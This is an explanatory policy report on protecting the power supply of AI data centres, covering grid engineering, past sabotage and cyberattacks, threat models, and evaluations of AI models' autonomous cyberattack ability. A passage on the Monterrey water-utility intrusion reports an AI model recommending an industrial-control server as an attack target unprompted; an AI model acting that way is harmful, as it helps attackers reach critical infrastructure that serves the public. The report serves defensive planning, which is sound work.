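# Physical and Cybersecurity Requirements for the Power Supply of AI Data Centres

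## How an AI data centre gets its power and what the present rules protect

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest new sites need as much electricity as a city, and they receive it through a few transmission lines, transformers and control systems. The physical and cybersecurity requirements for this supply are the laws, reliability rules, contracts and engineering standards that the equipment's owners follow to protect it from sabotage and intrusion. In the United States, the mandatory requirements are mainly meant to keep the wider grid stable. Maintaining power to a particular customer has mostly been left to that customer and its utility.

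A hypothetical campus draws 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), when all its servers are busy. The watt is a unit of power, the rate at which equipment uses energy. *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* (Behr, 2026) compares the demand of a gigawatt complex to that of a midsize or large American city. At full power for a year, the campus would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or about 2% of the 416 terawatt-hours that *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives for all the world's data centres in 2024. The campus has ten buildings of 100 MW each and is in the territory of PJM Interconnection, which runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. Three transmission lines bring its power to a single utility substation next to the site.

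### From the transmission lines to the servers

The three lines run at 230,000 volts (230 kV). Voltage is like the pressure in a water pipe and current is like the flow; power depends on the product of the two. The heat wasted in a wire rises with the square of the current, so delivering the same power at twice the voltage halves the current and cuts the loss to a quarter. At 230 kV, a single three-conductor alternating-current line supplying the whole campus would carry about 2,500 amperes in each conductor. If the three lines split the load equally, each conductor carries a little over 800 amperes. These lines belong to the bulk power system, the interconnected power plants and high-voltage transmission network that feeds local distribution.

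Current on this network reverses direction and back 60 times a second, which is the grid's frequency. Every large conventional generator from the Atlantic coast to the Great Plains turns in step with it. When generators produce more power than customers use, they speed up and the frequency rises. The reverse happens when they produce less, so operators have to match supply to demand continuously. Song and colleagues put peak demand on this eastern network at roughly 621 GW, so the campus accounts for about one six-hundredth of the total at the busiest hour and a larger share at night.

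At the utility's substation, the lines connect to circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt a transmission line's current. Protective relays signal the breakers to open. A modern relay is a small computer that measures current and voltage to detect faults, such as a tree touching a line. The relay and breaker can usually clear a fault in about a tenth of a second, but in that time the voltage sags for many miles around. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, the mandatory security rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), cover the utility's relays and the machines that link them to its control room. The requirements are stricter for substations that are more important to the grid.

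The power then reaches the point of interconnection, where the customer's equipment joins the utility's network. This may be just a set of switches and a meter near a fence. Almost nothing happens there electrically, but it is an important legal boundary. The utility's property ends there, the customer's begins, and the conditions in a contract called the interconnection agreement replace most federal security rules.

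A second substation, on the customer's side, has transformers that lower the campus's supply from 230 kV to 34.5 kV. A transformer has two coils of wire around an iron core, and the ratio of turns between the coils sets the ratio of the voltages. Here the voltage falls by a factor of almost seven, and the current rises by the same factor. Cables carry the power to the ten buildings, where smaller transformers lower the voltage again to a few hundred volts.

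Each building has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the incoming power and the servers, made up of batteries and the electronics that charge and discharge them. Its controller continuously monitors the incoming voltage, and if the voltage leaves a permitted band, the batteries take over before the servers are affected. The batteries hold enough energy for a few minutes. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that UPS batteries are in use for less than 0.1% of their working life.

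The batteries supply power until the backup generators start. Most sites use diesel generators, though some use gas turbines or fuel cells. This equipment is behind the meter, on the customer's side, and normally carries no load. An automatic transfer switch disconnects a building from the grid and connects it to the generators. The campus would need 400 generators of 2.5 MW each, a common size, to replace its full grid supply.

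Power supplies in the server racks turn alternating current into direct current, conventionally at 48 volts, and further converters bring it below 1 volt at the chip. As racks grow, designers are moving to 800 volts because lower voltages require very high currents. Song and colleagues calculate that a rack drawing 1 MW would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts. The same electronics change how the site responds to the grid. If the voltage drops by 10%, an electric heater uses less power, whereas a server's power supply draws about 11% more current to keep its output constant. PJM's *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026) defines a large computational load partly by its supply through power electronics. It is a draft planning rule for sites whose behaviour may significantly affect grid voltage during disturbances.

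The usual division of ownership and control on such a campus looks like this:

| Stage | Typical voltage | Usual owner | Computers in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission lines | 230 kV | Utility, with PJM directing operation | Energy management systems in the PJM and utility control rooms |
| Utility substation | 230 kV | Utility | Protective relays and a gateway to the utility's control room |
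| Point of interconnection | 230 kV | Boundary between the two; the utility usually owns the meter | Meter and the equipment that reports its readings |
| Customer's substation | 230 kV to 34.5 kV | Data-centre company | The customer's own relays and a site power-management system |
| UPS | A few hundred volts | Data-centre company | UPS controllers, often on the building's management network |
| Backup generators | A few hundred volts to medium voltage | Data-centre company | Engine controllers and transfer switches |
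| Servers | 48 volts and below | Data-centre company or its tenant | Server firmware and the software that schedules computing jobs |

In practice, ownership is more complicated. Some utilities own the customer's substation as well as their own. A developer may own the buildings and lease them to an AI company, and an outside energy firm may run a power plant on the site. Anyone drafting a requirement has to find out who sets the relays and who holds the passwords, because the company named in the interconnection agreement may do neither.

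Most of the computers in the last column are operational technology, meaning computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The job scheduler is instead ordinary software of the kind any cloud company runs, but it can change the campus's demand by hundreds of megawatts by starting or stopping work. That makes it a grid-facing system, a term for any data-centre system whose misuse could change the power the site draws from the grid or sends to it.

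### Why AI sites differ from older large customers

Utilities have supplied hundreds of megawatts to aluminium smelters and steelworks for decades, but a gigawatt at one address is unusual, as is demand that stays so steady from hour to hour. Grid companies take plants and lines out of service for maintenance in spring and autumn, when homes and offices use less power. Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, told federal regulators in October that data-centre demand is "like a rising sea level", present at every hour of the day. According to PJM (2026), it had to use emergency procedures in unseasonable heat that month while equipment was out for maintenance, which Pilong said would not have happened two or three years earlier.

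Demand is growing fast, but how much it will grow is uncertain. PJM serves about 10 GW of large computational loads today and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). The increase may be less than 30 GW. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities in the region had already lowered their forecasts for large customers by early November. Analysts at the bank Jefferies thought that a planned purchase of extra generating capacity might shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW.

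Data centres also cluster near fibre-optic connections, suitable land and other data centres, so many of them can react to the same fault. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia, not caused by an attack, led numerous data centres to switch from the grid to their backup supplies. The lost demand was roughly 3 GW according to Henry's *Large Load Risk*, 3.8 GW according to the August headline of Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, and nearly 3.9 GW according to PJM's November account. It was the largest such transfer in PJM's history. Data centre operators choose the voltage at which their equipment disconnects from the grid, and PJM notes that the switch can happen even when the transmission system's own protection clears a routine fault correctly. The sudden loss of demand left generators across the eastern network producing more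 power than was needed, which made frequency jump. Voltages also changed. PJM's control room managed the event safely, but PJM still describes the scale and speed of the transfer as a serious threat to the grid. An earlier event in Virginia, in 2024, removed about 1.5 GW of demand.

Size and clustering matter more because demand can change quickly. In an older data centre, thousands of machines do unrelated jobs, and their fluctuations largely cancel. If each of *N* machines varies independently by a typical amount *s*, the total varies by about *s*√*N*. During AI training, the chips all calculate at the same time, then all pause to exchange results, so the total swings by *sN*. For 100,000 chips that each swing by half a kilowatt, the total varies by around 0.16 MW if they work independently and 50 MW if they are synchronised. Behr, drawing on a NERC white paper, reports that a large site's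 demand can fall by 300 MW within moments when a training phase ends, and rise again just as abruptly. Site operators do not usually warn the grid's control rooms beforehand.

The power drawn by steelmakers' arc furnaces also swings sharply from second to second, but mainly because of the way scrap metal melts. On an AI campus, software sets the pattern, so an engineer's update, a bug or an intruder can alter it. It is less certain how much of the swing reaches the grid, because batteries, converters and cooling equipment all reshape it first, as Song and colleagues stress. Dion Harris of the chipmaker NVIDIA told Behr that features in the company's Blackwell systems smooth out the sharpest changes, but he was describing his own company's product, and older hardware will stay in service for years. Even where the smoothing works well, some of it depends on firmware and settings that need protection.

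### Two aims of protection

Two things can need protecting, and treating them as one causes much confusion. The first is the data centre's power supply, which should not fail because someone has damaged a transformer or broken into a utility's control system. The second is the grid, whose other customers should not suffer because the campus has dropped a gigawatt of demand or made its demand oscillate, whether by accident or through an intruder's actions.

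HSToday's *Interdependency*, an article on the security ties between utilities and data centres, includes a sample risk register. It assigns utilities the risk that an attack on their equipment cuts off a data centre, and rates the likelihood as high for a cyberattack and medium for a physical one. It assigns data centres the reverse risk, that an attack on their systems destabilises the grid, and rates the likelihood as medium for a cyberattack and low for a physical attack, for which it reports no known precedent. These ratings are practitioners' judgements offered as an example, not measured frequencies. The allocation of responsibility is more significant, because it makes data centre companies responsible for the risk to the grid even though the CIP standards mostly do not cover them.

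Protecting the servers can conflict with protecting the grid. On 22 July the data centres' backup systems shielded the servers from a disturbed supply, as intended, but in doing so they removed nearly 3.9 GW of demand from the grid at once. Under a rule based only on whether servers kept running, this would have counted as a success.

If an attack disabled the utility substation where the example campus's three lines meet, the campus would lose its entire grid supply, perhaps for months if large equipment needed replacing. The grid, by contrast, would suddenly lose 1 GW of demand, about a quarter of the loss it absorbed in July. A rule based only on the stability of the wider system could reasonably give such a substation low priority. HSToday's register recommends extending the methods of CIP-014, NERC's physical security standard, to all critical facilities that connect to data centres.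 That would mean choosing to protect the customer's supply for its own sake.

In early December 2026, US rules on protecting the grid from data centres were changing quickly, while rules on security were changing much less. No NERC standard in force applied to a data centre merely because it used a great deal of power, since NERC's rules bind only the organisations on its register, chiefly utilities, grid operators and generator owners. NERC's May alert on computational loads likewise placed reporting duties on entities already registered, as Morgan Lewis, a law firm, explains in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). On 16 July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to file standards for computational loads by 31 December and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. According to Walton's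 *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026), the draft standards passed their final ballot in October and would cover computational loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. The example campus is twenty times the 50 MW threshold. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November, as Patel reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). PJM's proposal would require large computational loads to stay connected during brief disturbances of voltage and frequency. It would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites at least a year to comply. Neither proposal was yet in force. FERC's July order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), deals with grid stability and does not mention physical security or cybersecurity.

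## Deciding what to defend against: attacks that cut off the power

Anyone writing a security requirement must first decide which attackers it should stop. A fence that keeps out a copper thief won't stop a bullet or a login with a stolen password. Engineers record this decision in a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, their money, skill and equipment, how much damage they could do and how long repairs would take.

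The nuclear industry decides what to defend against using a formal method called a design basis threat, which HSToday recommends for utilities and data centres. The owner separates the equipment it cannot do without, which the article calls "diamonds", from the replaceable "pencils". It then describes credible adversaries from documented intelligence, designs protection that would defeat them, and repeats the exercise regularly because attackers change. The description is a standard for judging designs. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which the article quotes, states that it is "not intended to be a statement about actual, prevailing threats". The description also limits the owner's responsibility, since somebody else has to deal with any stronger attacker.

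Repair time matters as much as the number of megawatts lost. A rough measure of the risk to a customer is:

Expected yearly loss = successful attacks per year × megawatts lost × hours until power returns

Suppose one kind of attack cuts off the 1 GW example campus for six hours once in ten years. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 × 6, or 600 megawatt-hours a year. Another kind succeeds once in 200 years, but the damage takes 60 days to repair. Its expected loss is 0.005 × 1,000 × 1,440, or 7,200 megawatt-hours a year, twelve times as much. HSToday reports that high-voltage transformers and gas turbines can take two to five years to deliver, so 60 days is not an extreme assumption for a site without spares. Nobody knows the yearly frequency of most attacks with any confidence. The amount of power lost and the length of the outage are easier to estimate, and past cases help.

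### Gunfire, arson and drones

On 16 April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. Grid operators rerouted power, so no customers suffered a lasting outage, but the substation's owner, the utility PG&E, spent more than $15 million and took 27 days to bring it back into service. Investigators inferred from the scale of the attack that several people took part, according to HSToday, but prosecutors have never charged anyone and the motive is unknown. The attack led to NERC's CIP-014 standard.

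The attack in Moore County, North Carolina, did less damage to equipment but had much worse consequences for customers. On 3 December 2022, gunfire disabled two substations and cut off electricity to about 45,000 customers, according to the utility, Duke Energy. HSToday reports that the outage lasted nearly five days and that the authorities ruled one resident's death a homicide. They have charged nobody in this case either. Moore County lacked the spare routes that the grid around Metcalf had. The example campus more closely resembles Moore County, because its three transmission lines all end at one substation.

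Police have stopped other attacks before they cut off any customers. HSToday describes two people with white nationalist beliefs, arrested in February 2023, who planned to shoot at up to five substations around Baltimore. A Tennessee man with white supremacist affiliations, arrested in November 2024 and since convicted, planned to fly explosives to a substation by drone. His plan is a reason not to assume that attackers will come by road.

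Arsonists have attacked Berlin's power network twice in four months, and both times they mentioned AI. RazomUA's *Berlin blackout* reports that a fire on high-voltage towers on 9 September 2025 left large areas of the city without power. About 50,000 homes and businesses lost supply, and the last were reconnected after around 60 hours. An anonymous letter claimed responsibility, named a nearby technology park as the target, and listed artificial intelligence among the fields its companies worked in.

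The second fire, on 3 January 2026, destroyed cables on a bridge in the south-west of the city. It cut off power to about 45,000 households, 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes, in what the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw calls Berlin's longest outage since 1945 (OSW, 2026). The outage affected about 100,000 people in below-freezing temperatures. Two-thirds of the households still had no electricity two days later, DW reported, and crews completed a temporary repair on 7 January. The Volcano Group, a far-left network, claimed responsibility. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* quotes the group's complaint about the "insatiable" energy demands of AI and other digital technologies, and *Thousands of Berliners lost power for days after climate activists struck*, by Tanno, Shukla and Kappeler, reports that the group also cited fossil fuels.

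The authorities accept the Volcano Group's statement as genuine, though RTÉ reported that federal prosecutors were still investigating. Hostility to AI's electricity use is therefore a documented motive for sabotage, at least as one grievance among several. The people who lost their heating had no particular connection with AI. Such a group may attack the cables and substations outside a data centre rather than the data centre itself, because they are easier to reach and serve many other customers. In early September 2026, German authorities were investigating two more power distribution disruptions as possible sabotage, according to ABC News' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026).

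Military forces have also attacked data centres. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS confirmed the damage, including disrupted power delivery, in a statement quoted by Fortune (*Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Firefighting water damaged more equipment. The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026), and AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site again later that month, and AWS helped customers move their work to other regions (Free Press Journal, *Iran hits Amazon Web Services building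 in Bahrain*). In Russia, a drone strike on the city of Vladimir hit a data centre of the internet company Yandex, the third such strike by DCD's count (*Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*).

Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* adds that the March attack took two of the Emirates region's three availability zones offline. An availability zone is a group of data centres with its own power and network connections, so that an accident in one should leave the others running. If each zone has a 1% chance of failing in a given month and the failures are independent, two particular zones fail in the same month about once in 10,000 months. That calculation doesn't apply when an attacker chooses both targets, because the failures are no longer independent. Similarly, the campus's three lines protect it well against storms and worn-out parts but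 poorly against an attack on the place where they meet.

### Intrusions into power companies

The best-documented outages from hacking happened in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, intruders in the control systems of three regional distribution companies cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Investigators from the SANS Institute, a security training body, and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre concluded that the intruders had been inside for at least six months. Stricter control of remote access and closer monitoring might have exposed them. Staff restored power by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand, and they ran parts of the network manually long afterwards. On 17 December 2016, a second attack disabled a transmission substation near Kyiv, cutting about 200 MW, roughly a fifth of the city's demand, for a little over an hour. The United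 States has charged officers from Sandworm, a unit of Russia's military intelligence service, over both attacks.

These were operations by a major intelligence service, yet a few people with rifles or firelighters have caused greater losses. Multiplying the number of customers by the longest outage gives 1.35 million customer-hours for Ukraine in 2015, about 5 million for Moore County and slightly less than that for Berlin in January 2026. The true totals are lower because crews reconnected people gradually. The difference comes mostly from repair time, since the heavy equipment in Ukraine survived and people could switch it back on, while in Moore County and Berlin it had to be repaired. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the 2016 attackers had also meant to cause lasting physical damage and had failed. If he is right, the short outage in 2016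 partly reflects their mistakes and is a poor guide to the next attempt.

Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon have caused no known outage. US agencies said in February 2024 that the group had broken into the office networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that in August 2026 US authorities disrupted another China-backed campaign, which had used hijacked internet-connected devices against power companies and the Department of Energy. Its resemblance to Volt Typhoon's activity does not establish that the group was behind it. A threat model based on past outages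 would put the damage from such intruders at zero, which is clearly wrong. The evidence shows intruders gaining access and waiting, so a requirement has to address how quickly a company would detect them.

Poland came closer to an outage on 29 December 2025. Intruders attacked more than thirty wind and solar sites, a manufacturer, and a power plant that also heats the homes of almost half a million people. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found that they had ruined some control equipment, so grid companies could no longer monitor or control the wind and solar sites remotely. The sites kept generating and the heating stayed on. Some sites lacked basic precautions, such as a second login step and changed factory passwords. Analysts disagree about who did it. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* names Sandworm, as did the security company ESET with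 moderate confidence, while CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a different Russian group. The disagreement matters little to the owner of a similar site, since both groups are state services with long experience of targeting power companies.

Less ambitious state-linked hackers look for equipment that its owners have left exposed to the internet. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US agencies, describes a campaign since at least March 2026 against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and similar machinery. Data centres have many of them. The intruders disrupted controllers at government, water and energy organisations, causing operational disruption and financial losses for some victims. In some cases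 the intruders' changes let equipment run into unsafe conditions without an alarm. The agencies' main advice is to take controllers off the public internet, which is cheap. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* points out that the agencies have not said how many organisations the campaign disrupted.

A reported British case would be more serious, if confirmed. Power Technology's *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (2026) relays newspaper accounts that Iran-linked hackers shut down a small generating plant for four days, but does not name the plant. The reported outage lasted sixteen times as long as the longest in Ukraine in 2015, though it affected only one small generator. The case is relevant to AI campuses because many now plan to build power plants on site.

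Criminals usually want money and get it by attacking office systems. In October 2026, an intrusion disrupted billing and telephones at the Sangre de Cristo Electric Association, a Colorado cooperative, and the extortion group INC Ransom said it had stolen data (Topping, 2026, *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado*). Such attacks can still threaten the power supply if a company runs its office and its power switches on the same network, or if it shuts down operations as a precaution.

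### The argument that rival states would sabotage AI projects

The attackers discussed so far had reasons to hit the power supply of a city or a country. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI projects give states a different reason. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with far more capable AI than its rivals could gain a decisive military advantage, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They expect rivals to find either outcome intolerable and to try to stop the project before it succeeds.

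"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states already have the means to sabotage a rival's AI projects. A state could begin with espionage and covert interference in a model's training. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants and, at the extreme, fire missiles. The paper argues that each government, knowing that the others can do this, would hold back from a bid for dominance. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. It also recommends building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

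If the threat of sabotage keeps the peace, a data centre that no rival could disrupt would weaken deterrence, and a rival might strike before the defences were finished. Few regulators would refuse to protect a substation for that reason, and the paper itself calls for better security against terrorists and thieves. But the risk of provoking a strike suggests that protection against states is a matter of foreign policy as well as engineering.

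Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt that MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, when it is unsure how close its rival is to success and whether the damage will delay the project or start a war. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one, because AI progress can come from better algorithms that leave no sign visible from outside. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information and that the alternatives are worse.

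Cutting off electricity is also unlikely to stop a project permanently. Developers save the state of a training run at regular intervals, so a four-day outage delays the run by four days plus the time needed to redo the work since the last save. A company with several sites can move the work, as AWS's customers did. Destroying a substation's transformers would delay work at one site by months, which could matter a great deal in a close race. But to stop the project, the attacker would have to repeat this wherever the developer had enough chips.

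The Gulf strikes settle part of this dispute, because in March 2026 Iran openly attacked a large American company's data centres. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* cites Iranian state media, which said the aim was to investigate the centres' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The war had already begun, and Iran was not trying to halt the training of a particular model. The case is therefore good evidence that data centres are wartime targets, but weak evidence that a rival would sabotage one in peacetime to slow down AI research, and no public case of such sabotage is known. An owner planning for the next ten years can reasonably treat the wartime risk as real and the peacetime risk as plausible but unmeasured.

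### What AI adds to an attacker's abilities

Industrial sabotage by computer has been rare partly because an intruder has to both get into a network and understand the machinery well enough to do harm with it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats understanding the machinery as the remaining barrier, but AI models are improving at both tasks.

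The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on industrial controls called Cooling Tower. It has seven steps, and the attacker succeeds by disrupting the cooling at an imaginary power plant. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got beyond the third. By May, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all seven steps in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

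The two results use different scales, since one is an average number of steps and the other is a share of complete runs. Even so, going from a maximum of three steps to all seven in a few months is a large change. The exact success rate is much less certain, because three successes in ten attempts give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. An attacker could also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

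A real power company would give an attacker fewer chances than AISI's test networks, which are small and contain deliberate weaknesses. The model starts with access, nobody is watching, and it is not penalised for setting off alarms. The think tank IFP, which wants binding security rules for data centres, concedes that the result does not prove that someone with Mythos could compromise a well-protected plant. The test shows that a model can now carry out a whole industrial attack without human help when no one resists, but it does not measure how much resistance would be enough to stop one.

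AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Using a different method, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. Anthropic later described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. The tests it named for Mythos 5.1, such as finding and exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, concern ordinary software more than industrial machinery, so they are better evidence of how a model could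 help an intruder get into a system than of what the intruder could then do to the breakers.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but a company cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap held, a downloadable equivalent of April's Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump in capability. A requirement that takes two years to come into force should still assume that they will have repeated it by then.

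In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written programs against Siemens controllers at American sites, with energy and commercial facilities among the most targeted sectors. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) states that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. The agencies judged that the hackers were mainly gathering information and preparing for later disruption.

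An intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 suggests how AI could widen the set of targets. Claw Times reports that Dragos found the attacker had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The attacker asked Claude to map the utility's office network. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* reports that the model then identified a server connected to industrial equipment and recommended it as a target, without being told to look for one. A criminal who knows nothing about power systems might similarly come across a data centre's electrical controls while looking for files to ransom.

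Controlled experiments suggest a more limited threat. Researchers at the security company Forescout had Claude adapt a known attack from one industrial controller to another. According to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, this took about eight and a half hours and $536 in usage fees, and needed a good deal of expert help to get past dead ends. TechRadar concludes that the effort and cost make such attacks impractical for criminals. The need for expert help supports that conclusion better than the cost does, since $536 is trivial beside a typical ransom. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that significant hurdles remain before a model could do the same without guidance, but Cooling Tower suggests that the need for expert help is shrinking.

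Even full access to a controller may achieve little. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real controllers, notes at the outset that a command may not affect the physical process, or that the controller's own program may overwrite it a moment later. A threat model can reasonably assume that AI gives criminals and minor state groups some of the skills that only major intelligence services used to have. AI makes much less difference to shootings and arson, which never needed much skill, and it does not affect transformer delivery times.

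### Which attackers a commercial site should withstand

Here, a site withstands an attack if it keeps its essential systems running throughout and regains full power within a period its owner stated in advance. It is reasonable to hold a commercial owner to this standard if that kind of attacker has struck in peacetime and a private company can lawfully buy adequate protection at a tolerable cost. Both conditions hold for most of the attackers described above, but not for armed forces, because no data centre company can run an air defence system. They hold only partly for a major intelligence service, which can keep trying for years.

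The table's last column is a judgement based on these cases, and no US rule yet sets such a scale for data centres. The table has no row for insiders, such as employees or contractors with keys and passwords, because any of the attackers listed might recruit one.

| Attacker | Usual aim | Resources | Damage and repair time | Reasonable requirement for a commercial site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal or thief | Mischief or scrap metal | Hand tools | Usually local; hours or days | Withstand |
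| Lone extremist | Publicity or social disorder | A firearm or small drone | One transformer could take months or years to replace without a spare | Withstand |
| Small organised group | Political, or unknown | Firearms or fire, planning and local knowledge | Outages of two to five days in Moore County and Berlin; 27 days of repairs at Metcalf | Withstand, with the utility's help outside the fence |
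| Criminal hackers | Ransom | Stolen passwords, rented tools and AI models | Billing and telephones in Colorado; potentially days of lost power if networks are not separate | Withstand |
| State-linked hackers seeking easy targets | Disruption and propaganda | Internet scanning and AI-written tools | Disrupted controllers in the US; a reported four-day shutdown in Britain | Withstand |
| Major intelligence service | Sabotage, or access for a future crisis | Years of preparation and specialist staff | Up to six hours in Ukraine; ruined control equipment in Poland | Detect, contain and recover; no guarantee of keeping the intruder out |
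| Armed forces | Military advantage | Drones and missiles | Prolonged recovery in the Gulf | Recover, if necessary at another site; defence is the government's job |

The third row is the hardest to put into practice. The example campus could protect everything on its own land against a small group and still lose its whole supply if the group attacked the utility's substation. The data centre company cannot build walls on land it does not own, and the utility has little reason to spend its other customers' money on protecting one campus. A requirement therefore has to either bind both companies or make the campus arrange a second supply route or enough backup power to last until the substation is repaired.

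Even if the rule does not require sites to defend against hostile states, a recovery requirement already covers much of the damage a state could do. A campus that can cope with losing its substation for two months can do so whether the cause was a missile, a rifle or a fire in an old transformer. Someone could still object that the rule should cover hostile states because they are the attackers an AI company should fear most. This objection has some force for sites that do military work, and a government that considers a site vital to national security can set stricter terms and help to pay for them.

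## Deciding what to defend against: attacks that use the data centre's demand to harm the grid

The attacks described so far take electricity away from a data centre. An attacker might instead use the data centre to disturb the grid, by making its demand drop, jump or swing. There is no public record of anyone doing this on purpose, but accidents have produced the same physical effect on a large scale. It is unclear whether an attacker could cause it at will, or whether the result would be worse than the accidents.

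### Why a change in demand disturbs the grid

When demand disappears, the surplus power speeds up the generators, and frequency at first rises at this rate:

Rise in frequency per second = 60 × surplus power ÷ (2 × *H* × *S*)

*S* is the combined capacity of the running generators, and *H* is the number of seconds their rotational energy could supply that capacity. With illustrative values of 400 GW and 4 seconds, losing the whole 1 GW example campus raises frequency by about 0.019 hertz (Hz) in the first second. Automatic controls on the turbines then reduce output, and frequency levels off. A smaller grid has a smaller *S*, so the same loss raises its frequency more.

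Voltage rises too, mostly near the lost demand. A busy transmission line absorbs reactive power, which sustains the magnetic fields around the wires but delivers no net energy. The amount absorbed grows with the square of the current, so utilities switch on capacitor banks when lines are busy to supply reactive power and hold the voltage up. If the demand suddenly vanishes, the lines absorb much less reactive power, but the capacitors are still on and push the voltage too high.

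The effect of a rhythmic swing in demand depends on its timing as well as its size. Generators in distant regions, joined by transmission lines, behave a little like weights joined by springs, and they rock against each other at certain natural frequencies. Demand that rises and falls at one of these frequencies adds a small push on every cycle, so the rocking builds up. A simple oscillator pushed at its natural frequency moves about 1/(2ζ) times as far as it would under a steady push of the same strength, where the damping ratio ζ measures how quickly the motion dies away by itself. At 5% damping, it moves about ten times as far.

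In January 2019, faulty controls at a Florida power plant made its output swing by about 200 MW, and instruments as far away as New England detected the oscillation. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a voluntary guideline, warns that AI data centres could force similar oscillations on the grid. It also reports that a cryptocurrency mine in Texas and a data centre in the territory of Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, have already caused a different kind of oscillation through unintended interactions between control systems.

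### Two accidents in Virginia

Both of the best-documented losses of data-centre demand began with a minor equipment failure on a 230 kV line in Dominion's territory.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | A surge-protection device | A wire that pulled out of its connector |
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
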